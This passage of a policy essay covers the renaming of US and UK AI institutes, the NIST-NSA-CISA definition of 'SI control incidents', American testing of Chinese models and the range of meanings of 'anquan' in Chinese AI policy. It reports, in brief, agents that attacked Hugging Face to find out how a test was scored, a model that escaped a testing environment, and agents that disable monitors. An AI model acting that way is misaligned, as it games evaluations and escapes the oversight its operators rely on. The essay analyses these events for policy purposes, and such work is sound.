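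AI researchers and companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order defines Super Intelligence more broadly, as whatever existing federal law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter meets this definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

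The order doesn't appear to have named the center, but it almost certainly prompted the second renaming, which falls between September 29 and October 16. In mid-August, a member of Congress still called the center CAISI in a letter to Lutnick. On September 30, the day after the order, NIST edited its general page on the technology, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. The name CAISSI was in use by October 16, on guidance written jointly with other agencies. The NSA's center for the field had also become the Super Intelligence Security Center by then.

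The renaming did more than swap two words. A plain substitution would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The new name puts innovation ahead of standards, and its initials differ from the old ones by one letter.

The mandate hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other substantive difference is that the center now works with "NIST staff", whereas the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. That edit may predate the new name. The center still tests for the same risks and still looks for malign influence only in adversaries' systems. The words "super intelligence" in its name do not mean that it has taken up the problem of controlling machines smarter than people.

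Usage has remained mixed. Giella found that officials mostly complied, but half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that Congress would use the new term only for models at or near the high level of capability it originally described, which would preserve a useful distinction. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but under the order's definition such a ban would also cover junk-mail filters.

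### Control incidents

The October guidance is also the clearest evidence that the center deals with misalignment at all. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA (the government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency), is voluntary and addressed mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. It introduces the term "SI control incident", which spans both safety and security.

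A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and may exist to define the agent's task or to keep it under human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way.

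The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between harm that a system does and harm done to it. But the definition of a control incident also depends on human intent, since it excludes attacks, and on the breach of an owner's policy, which is Singhal's test. The agencies have in effect combined the three ways of separating safety from security to identify misaligned conduct.

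The definition works quite well on the events of July 2026. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, so both labels can apply. The definition also covers Mythos 5's attack during the British test, since the word "implicit" covers limits that nobody had spelled out. A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves physical machinery in ways it shouldn't.

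A control incident is much milder than loss of control as the international report defines it, since the operator may stop the agent within minutes. It is closer to the European definition. The agencies expect severity to vary and leave scoring it to future work. They also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The message-board activity that an OpenAI team noticed in May would have qualified as at least a near-miss.

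The NSA's announcement describes control incidents less precisely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). The full definition also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A developer who relied on the announcement might therefore see nothing to record when an agent disables its monitor inside a sealed test, because no one has been harmed yet.

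The definition leaves out the reason for the conduct. It applies only once an agent has acted, so it doesn't cover a model that has learned the wrong goal but has had no opportunity to pursue it. That is sensible in guidance for people responding to an emergency, but none of the center's six tasks is to find out why training produces such models. The British institute pays outside researchers to study that question, and its own staff pursued it after the Mythos 5 attack. The nearest thing on the center's page is a research blog post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". Cheating is at least a tendency, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat.

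Other parts of NIST also treat safety problems as a branch of cybersecurity. In May 2026, its cybersecurity and privacy program held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The program may now revise its general guide to cybersecurity incidents accordingly. A more traditional engineer would cover malfunctions in a separate guide, but a company with an AI agent out of control on its network may prefer a single guide for all incidents.

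### Tests of Chinese models

The center's evaluations of Chinese models follow from the third and fourth tasks in Lutnick's statement and from a more specific instruction in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, the center was to research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The wording appears in a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee that deals with competition with China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

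"Alignment" here has almost the reverse of its usual meaning in safety research. Chinese content rules push developers to train their models to repeat the party's account of events, and a model that does so is well aligned in the technical sense, because it does what its developer intended. The plan asks the center to look for models that the wrong people have succeeded in controlling, whereas misalignment research looks for cases where control fails, whoever the developer is.

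The evaluations cover the main Chinese developers. In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on June 16. These are the two open models that the British institute compared with closed ones. In July the two institutes jointly evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Khanna's letter cites their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws or to carry out cyberattacks.

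That finding concerns a model's willingness to attempt an attack. The attempt may fail, so the result has to be read alongside a measure of skill. The finding also matters less for a downloadable model than for a closed one, because a criminal who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Good safeguards would have made Kimi K3 harder to misuse but would not have prevented misuse.

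In August, according to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported the escape called the model "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done much the same a few weeks earlier. Khanna nevertheless raised the episode as one of the "security vulnerabilities" of a Chinese product, and asked how the department would keep future Chinese releases from causing similar incidents. If the cause is training that rewards finished tasks, as the British researchers suspect for Mythos 5, the developer's nationality has little to do with it.

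A program like this calls for caution, partly because the center is also supposed to help American technology dominate, and a harsh report on a Chinese rival serves that goal. Involving a second government, as in the Kimi K3 test, partly addresses this. Political content is also harder to measure than hacking skill, because someone has to decide which statements are propaganda and which are opinions that Beijing shares. The results need a baseline from American models given the same questions in the same languages, since any model trained on text from the internet will repeat some official Chinese claims. Testing only foreign systems for covert behaviour also cannot show whether domestic ones are better.

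By August 2026, the political part of the program had become a dispute over unpublished findings. Khanna cited reports that the center had stopped publishing its findings on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. He called this a "critical gap" and asked whether the center would test future models for propaganda at all. The Action Plan called for publication "as appropriate", so the administration was free to decide what to publish. Still, if the reports are right, it is odd that the government withheld findings it had publicly asked for.

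### Leadership, publication and the White House

Khanna's letter, dated August 13, also described how the center had lost its leaders. The AI researcher Collin Burns left the director's job in April, four days after starting it. Khanna wrote that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Chris Fall took over and left in July after three months. Khanna calls Fall's departure a resignation but elsewhere cites public reports that the White House had ousted both men. Arvind Raman became the center's acting head while remaining director of NIST.

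The letter also asked Lutnick to justify two reported decisions: the center had removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies, and it had been blocked from publishing assessments of models. The agreements are the center's only way to get access to unreleased models. Lutnick's statement made them voluntary, so a company can decline. Without the documents, outsiders can't easily tell what the companies have promised.

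In November the center still had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, added that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics told the Associated Press that such an arrangement could politicise decisions on matters like bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

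A center with direct access to the president might well get a warning about a dangerous model heard sooner than one that files reports with NIST. But someone could also soften the warning along the way, and outsiders could not easily tell. Published evaluations are the obvious way to check.

The report's statement that the center had "stopped publishing its research" is true only of the center's own results on particular models, the part of its work that a company or a foreign government might find embarrassing. The center was still publishing guidance on how to test models and handle incidents. Its guidance on control incidents had come out three weeks before the report. On November 24, sixteen days after the report, it issued a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), that is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is how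 much more a person can do with a model than without it. The British tests of criminal requests did not measure uplift, because they recorded only whether a model complied.

A small budget also limits the center. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the companies it most needs to watch are American. By August, OpenAI itself had asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support. In September, after the reports of agents escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. When the Associated Press wrote about the center in November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were policing themselves.

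## What anquan covers in Chinese AI policy

The British institute's old and new names normally have the same Chinese translation, so Chinese readers may not notice the change. Zhao, of Wuhan University, opens an argument for a separate Chinese word for security with this example. The ambiguity is greater in Chinese AI policy, where a document on AI *anquan* may be about subversive text, stolen data, a shortage of chips or machines that escape human control.

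### How context supplies the difference

*Anquan* is often part of a compound. *Gongneng anquan* (功能安全) is the engineering term for functional safety, which depends on electronic controls, such as those in a car's brakes, working correctly. *Wangluo anquan* (网络安全) is cybersecurity, and *guojia anquan* (国家安全) is national security. The first half of the compound makes it clear whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security".

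Zhao points out that Chinese has fixed compounds for information security and cybersecurity but no fixed term for security as a whole, which also includes supply chains, access rights and the protection of models from theft. Phrases that combine safety and security translate worst. "Safety-security co-assurance", in which safety and security engineers work separately and exchange evidence, becomes "*anquan-anquan* co-assurance" in Chinese.

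Zhao thinks this can lead to mistakes and gives a hypothetical example. The makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could still get past the check on software updates and change how the car perceives its surroundings. If the review documents call this an "*anquan* problem", reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete, without requesting an analysis of who might attack the car and how.

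English translations of *anquan* vary between "safety" and "security". Two Chinese government agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and similar services. Its Chinese authors translated *anquan* in the title as "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as "safety", reasoning that the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. That reasoning fits the clauses on inaccurate answers but not the first risk on the standard's list, incitement to subvert state power, which is neither an accident nor an attack on the model. CSET's translators switched to "security" for clauses on matters such as code audits and data leaks.

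TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, uses both "safety" and "security" for *anquan* in the official English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). It uses "safety" in the title, "safety and security risks" in a heading, and "security" in the first principle, which calls for equal emphasis on development and security. The table of contents of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) likewise translates *yansheng* (衍生) as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. A single English word in these texts is therefore weak support for an argument.

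Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), he writes "safety/security" where the meaning of *anquan* is unclear. The double term is clumsy, but it shows readers that choosing one word would have been a guess.

### Zhao's proposal

In May 2026, Zhao proposed keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security. Chinese officials already use *anbao* for protective arrangements. For example, China's embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies there have an *anbao* liaison mechanism to protect people and projects. Zhao considered *anfang* (安防), but Chinese speakers associate it with burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Under Zhao's glossary, AI safety would remain *rengong zhineng anquan* and AI security would become *rengong zhineng anbao*, so a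 Chinese translation would show the change in the British institute's name.

The strongest of the three objections Zhao answers is that it is too late to introduce a new term, since laws, standards, textbooks and professional qualifications all use *anquan* for security. Zhao would leave those names alone and start with new papers, courses and project documents, where authors could give the official term and add the new one in brackets. Zhao also argues that delay makes the problem worse, because once a vague word is built into checklists and database fields, people can no longer clarify it in conversation.

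The second objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao replies that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" didn't at first either. The third is that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. Zhao answers that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need a word for each. Engineers who want to study how a break-in leads to an accident need a name for each.

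The proposal would probably help engineers, and Zhao accepts that the word will die out if it doesn't. It would help readers of government policy much less, because Zhao leaves official names as they are. Zhao's glossary also has no entry for content security, the requirement that AI output respect political and social limits set by the party-state. A chatbot can praise a banned movement without injuring anyone in the safety engineer's sense and without anyone having attacked it, but Chinese officials regard this as one of the main *anquan* risks of AI.

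### National security and party rule

The broadest meaning of *anquan* in AI policy comes from national-security doctrine. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, quotes the National Security Law of 2015, which defines national security as the relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern, its sovereignty and territorial unity, the welfare of the people, economic development and other major interests. Under the law, the state also upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, and the entry concludes that national security ultimately means security for the Party.

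The conclusion is an interpretation, since the list also includes the people's welfare. But the doctrine does extend well beyond armies and spies, to "cultural security" and "ideological security". The dictionary lists Western-style democracy and the spread of diverse opinions online among the perceived threats to them.

TC260 brought this doctrine into AI policy in version 1.0 of its framework. The committee warned that AI-generated content could threaten ideological security, and it warned of "cognitive warfare", in which social media bots shape public values and interfere in other countries' affairs. It also counted trade restrictions as an AI risk, because "certain countries" might use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. American limits on chip sales are therefore an AI *anquan* problem in China, though an English-speaking safety engineer would probably not consider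 them a safety problem.

The doctrine also makes "controllable" ambiguous, since the word may mean that people can stop an AI system or that China can build one itself. Chinese leaders have for years asked for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they were mostly talking about national security and sovereign control of the technology. A white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, supports that reading. The paper, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), calls for "secure and controllable" development of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms so that China can escape a foreign "stranglehold".

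CAICT also included the use of AI to provide security. Its examples ranged from detecting intruders on networks to censoring online material and monitoring public opinion. In English, "AI safety" would not normally cover any of these.

National-security *anquan* can also be a reason to build AI faster. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy advisers often quote a Communist Party maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Officials who say they give equal weight to development and *anquan* may not see the two as opposites.

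### Content security

China's most detailed AI rules in the name of *anquan* concern what models write. The 2025 standard is aimed mainly at generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include subversion and separatism but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

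A developer applies the list from the beginning of training. Before collecting text from a source, the developer checks a random sample, and if more than 5% of it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the developer may not use that source. The developer then filters the remaining data. After training, testers question the model, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

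The test question bank described in an appendix should contain at least 2,000 questions, cover every language and format the service offers, and be updated at least once a month. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. The developer also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

Two more question banks test whether the model refuses at the right times. One holds at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the other at least 500 it should answer. The second bank must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics. In the standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the model had to refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions from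 the first bank and no more than 5% from the second.

How political this is in practice depends on the questions. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, argues that the standard puts the regime's political security first. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write sample questions, which were later marketed as a supplement. In the samples, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

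The standard requires at least 400 questions out of 2,000 on the eight "core values" risks, and some of those would be about terrorism or pornography, which Western companies also restrict. Most of the 31 risks would look familiar to a compliance officer in London. But a developer who wants permission to launch a service will care about the political questions far out of proportion to their number.

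Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models praised the government's efforts and named no programmes. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. Asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. The test was very small, but training on the sample questions would be expected to produce such answers.

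The standard does little about misalignment. Its tests examine a model's answers to questions, so an agent could answer questions about Taiwan flawlessly and still break into another company's servers to finish a task. The 2024 forerunner included a general warning for providers to watch for long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. The main text of the 2025 standard has no such clause, although TC260 was by then discussing these dangers in its governance frameworks.

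### Cyber and data security

In computing, *anquan* has an older meaning close to the English engineering sense of security. The 2025 standard requires developers to audit their code, check models for backdoors and monitor inputs for attacks. They must also separate the systems that train a model from those that run it for users. TC260's first framework lists theft of a model's parameters, poisoned training data and leaks of personal information. Much of this could appear on the English-language security agenda by Lin and colleagues.

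Chinese AI policy grew partly out of cybersecurity. TC260 wrote cybersecurity standards before it wrote about runaway AI, and it publishes its AI frameworks during the country's annual Cybersecurity Week. Some Chinese specialists think the older methods are reaching their limits. In a January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT told industry that AI *anquan* differs from traditional network and data *anquan*. It said that the risks take more complex forms, defences are still experimental, testing is harder, and established management methods don't fit well.

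### Public safety

In July 2024 the Party's leaders used *anquan* in a sense closer to disaster prevention. The Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. The clause falls under national security, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. The leaders mentioned AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the clause was about large-scale threats to the public and had nothing to do with censorship.

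The method is sensible, but it can't show which threats the leaders meant, and the Party's own explanations didn't settle the question. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

Public safety in Chinese AI policy also includes slower social harms. The second TC260 framework, released in September 2025, warned that users might become emotionally dependent on AI products that imitate human company. Interim measures on human-like AI services were in force by mid-July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly technology bulletin. The framework also covers falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity, land and water, and changing attitudes to childbirth. Few English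 speakers would call the last of these a safety or security problem, but it makes more sense in a doctrine that includes social stability.

### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Chinese officials discussed human control of AI well before they wrote standards for chatbots. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023, as Sheehan describes.

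In version 1.0 of its framework, published in September 2024, TC260 rather oddly listed "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" under ethical risks, next to discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The text describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans. The countermeasures listed for ethical risks don't match this danger well. They are data filtering and output checks to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI used in key sectors.

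*AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, released on September 15, 2025, treats it more seriously. TC260 issued the framework with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), contributors also included government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the framework, which groups them into risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and "derivative" risks to society and the environment.

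The framework makes preventing loss of control part of a governing principle, where it was previously one item among the ethical risks. Human control comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The appendix also requires "value alignment". The China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the framework's warning that nobody can rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control.

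The document's discussion of misuse notes that models learn from broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Terrorists could then use a model to find and apply that knowledge. One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer call this discussion perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement of the problem. They were less impressed by the section on open models, which warned that criminals could train malicious versions but proposed little beyond stronger assessment of inherited security flaws.

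The framework also introduced five grades of risk, based on how capable an AI system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. The grades run from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In principle, sector regulators could then set stricter requirements for a system that runs a power grid than for one that recommends films.

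Two Chinese commentators saw the new attention to extreme risks as a real change. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered it one of the most important updates. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the purpose had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang named national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival as things to protect. All three come under *anquan*, and Wang did not rank them.

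The warning about a sudden leap looks less useful after 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. The attack did not require self-awareness or any wish to rule humans. A circuit breaker would help in such a case only if someone noticed the problem and the agents had not found a way around the breaker.

TC260 released version 3.0 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan on September 14, 2026, two months after that attack, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported. The CAC again guided the work, and the committee organised research bodies and companies to draft the text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. According to its preface, AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and risks from cyberspace are spreading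 into the physical world.

In the same preface, TC260 states that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升). The committee asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed people's ability to predict and control it, and calls for vigilance. In 2025 the authors had written about a leap that might happen some day, but a year later the committee described a trend that it thought had begun. It still put innovation first, as it had in 2024.

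In November 2026 the warning also appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, which has much more political weight. An essay there titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* reported early signs that the most advanced models were escaping human constraints, and said that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month, Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in *Qiushi* makes the subject safer for other officials to raise, though it creates no duties for developers.

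### The company commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments organised by an industry alliance, the AIIA. The English version uses the phrase "AI safety and security" and proposes a system for testing models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

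Testing of that kind could cover deception, help with weapons or forbidden opinions about Taiwan. The China Media Project found that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the generative AI standard, and infers that they understood the pledge in the standard's political terms. The companies surely knew what the regulator wanted, but a company may test for more than one kind of danger, so the overlap doesn't show that they meant only political content.

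On July 26, 2025, CAICT and several partners presented a revised version of the pledge, the *China AI Safety Commitments Framework*, in Shanghai at a session hosted by China's counterpart to the Western institutes. The new version added promises to guard against frontier AI risks and to cooperate internationally on governance. CAICT also planned to work with the signatories on public disclosure and testing, according to IThome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The commitments remained voluntary, so their value depends largely on how much the companies disclose.

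### What developers have to obey

Chinese developers face legal duties on some of these subjects and only advice on others.

| Subject | Main documents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National security | National Security Law | Binding, but general |
| Content security | Filing rules, labelling standard, generative AI standard | Filing and labelling compulsory; generative AI standard formally recommended |
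| Cyber and data security | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | Binding |
| Public safety | Interim measures on human-like AI services; Third Plenum decision | Measures binding; decision sets party policy |
| Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | TC260's frameworks; company commitments | Advisory or voluntary |

The generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is harder to classify than the table suggests. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard. The 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content is a mandatory "GB" standard, as a guide by the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions explains. But a company must file its model with the CAC before it can legally launch a public service, and the generative AI standard exists partly to support that filing. Under the 2024 forerunner, providers were to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report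 when they filed. Ignoring the recommended standard would therefore be a considerable risk for a company.

The 2025 standard also moved the details of the question banks into an appendix marked "for reference", but kept the 90% pass rate and the obligation to refuse certain questions in the main text. CSET's translators doubted whether the authorities could enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how often they release new models.

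The frameworks have no comparable link to a licence. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document of the standards committee. Geopolitechs calls the first version a governance "toolbox". Under version 2.0, developers should build a circuit breaker, but the framework itself gives no regulator the power to punish those who don't.

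Advice of this kind can become binding rules. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards had taken effect by October. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States would. They also noted that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main reason for the binding rules so far. Labelling serves that purpose, and it is also much easier to check whether a video carries a label than whether a model would resist being shut down.

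On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle and faster legislation on AI, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* on the Chinese news site ifeng. A law could make some of the advice on loss of control compulsory.

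## Whether the renamings brought Western usage closer to anquan

On the day of the British renaming, the Center for AI Policy remarked that English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security, and that Chinese uses *anquan* for both. It did not say that Britain was moving towards Chinese usage, but the comparison invites the idea. Written out as an argument, the idea has four steps:

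1. *Anquan* joins safety and security, and Chinese officials put the security of the state first.
2. Since 2025, the British and American institutes have described AI risk as a matter of national security.
3. So both sides now treat AI risk as a branch of state security.
4. So Western usage has moved closer to *anquan*.

At least one description of the British renaming supports the claim that it brought Western usage closer to *anquan*. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, says the new name reflects "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks". If that is right, "security" in the British name means roughly what *anquan* means. But the entry is a short summary that puts the renaming in January 2025 instead of February, and Kyle himself presented the new name as a better description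 of what the institute already did.

### Checking the argument

The description of *anquan* fits official documents better than it fits how people use the word. Zhao insists that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, even without a settled word for it. The state isn't always the first concern, either, since an engineer who writes about *gongneng anquan* in a car is thinking about whether the brakes work. Even the Party's leaders placed AI *anquan* alongside food safety and disaster relief in July 2024.

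The claim about national security is largely true of Britain. In the written statement on the renaming, Kyle called national security "a key pillar" of the government's programme and listed protecting citizens from crime alongside it. In his letter to Onwurah, he described the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications".

The date in the argument is wrong, though, because both governments were already doing this work under the word "safety" before the renamings. The American taskforce on national-security testing, which NIST announced in November 2024, was part of what was then called the AI Safety Institute, and the British founding paper of 2023 included security in the institute's scope.

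The American names support the claim even less, since neither contains "security". The day after the first renaming, Carvao still saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", but found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to free innovators from limits. A month later, Carvao contrasted long-term safety with competitiveness rather than with security. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, took Lutnick to mean that the government would not abandon safety concerns, although "safety" was no longer in the name.

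The second American name shows even less about how officials understand safety and security, because it came from an order about vocabulary. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that applied the president's new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, so diplomats had to follow the same rule as the people who test AI models.

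Other Western governments kept "safety". Canada and Australia each have an AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute announced closer work with the Australian institute in May 2026, and a month later it published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

The evidence from Britain's agreement with Canada is more mixed. In May 2024 the two governments called it a "Science of AI Safety Partnership". The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces its successor, which covers the evaluation of frontier models, staff exchanges, technical standards and the sharing of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The joint project has therefore taken on the British label, and the new agreement gives intelligence channels a role. But the Canadian partner is still called a safety institute, and the same announcement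 describes a September meeting of ministers as being about "AI safety". These officials seem to switch between the two words without much thought, so it is risky to infer a doctrine from either.

### What the word covers and whom it protects

The claim that Western usage has converged with anquan treats three questions as one: how broad the term is, whom or what is to be protected, and which risks are included. A government can move closer to Chinese usage on one of these and further from it on another.

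The claim has some merit on breadth, because the British use of "security" has widened and in that respect become more like *anquan*. The British institute now applies the word to work on fraud, child abuse images and models that do not follow their operators' instructions, and it has published research on chatbots that flatter their users. Most of this falls outside security as ISO/IEC 27000 defines it.

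A word's breadth alone shows very little about policy. German also has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, but Germany does not share China's requirement that chatbots uphold socialist core values.

The more important difference is in what each government means to protect. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that each country can act on AI risk regardless of what the other does, because it considers this essential to its own national security. If he is right, officials in both capitals may well give "national security" as their reason, but they would be protecting different things. Under China's National Security Law, the state upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, whereas in Britain elections ordinarily change the governing party, and preventing this is not the security services' job.

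The two sides differ even on loss of control, where they seem closest. Sheehan and Singer name three fears that the second TC260 framework reflects: losing control of the information environment, the effects of AI on work and education, and AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". A Chinese official could want a circuit breaker because an AI system might hurt people, because it might act outside the Party's authority, or both.

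Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences. They collected official AI texts from 2023 to 2025 for the European Union, the United States and China, moved a window of fifteen words along the texts and recorded which words appeared in the same window. They then scored each pair of words by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\frac{\ln\left(\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right)}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

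Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares of windows containing each word, and $p(x,y)$ is the share containing both. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "robustness" (0.383) in the American texts. *Anquan* was closest to "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" and "rights/interests". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things: a product to certify in Europe, a system to optimise in the United States, and an infrastructure that the state must keep stable in China. They call this "structural incommensurability" and doubt that better coordination alone can overcome it.

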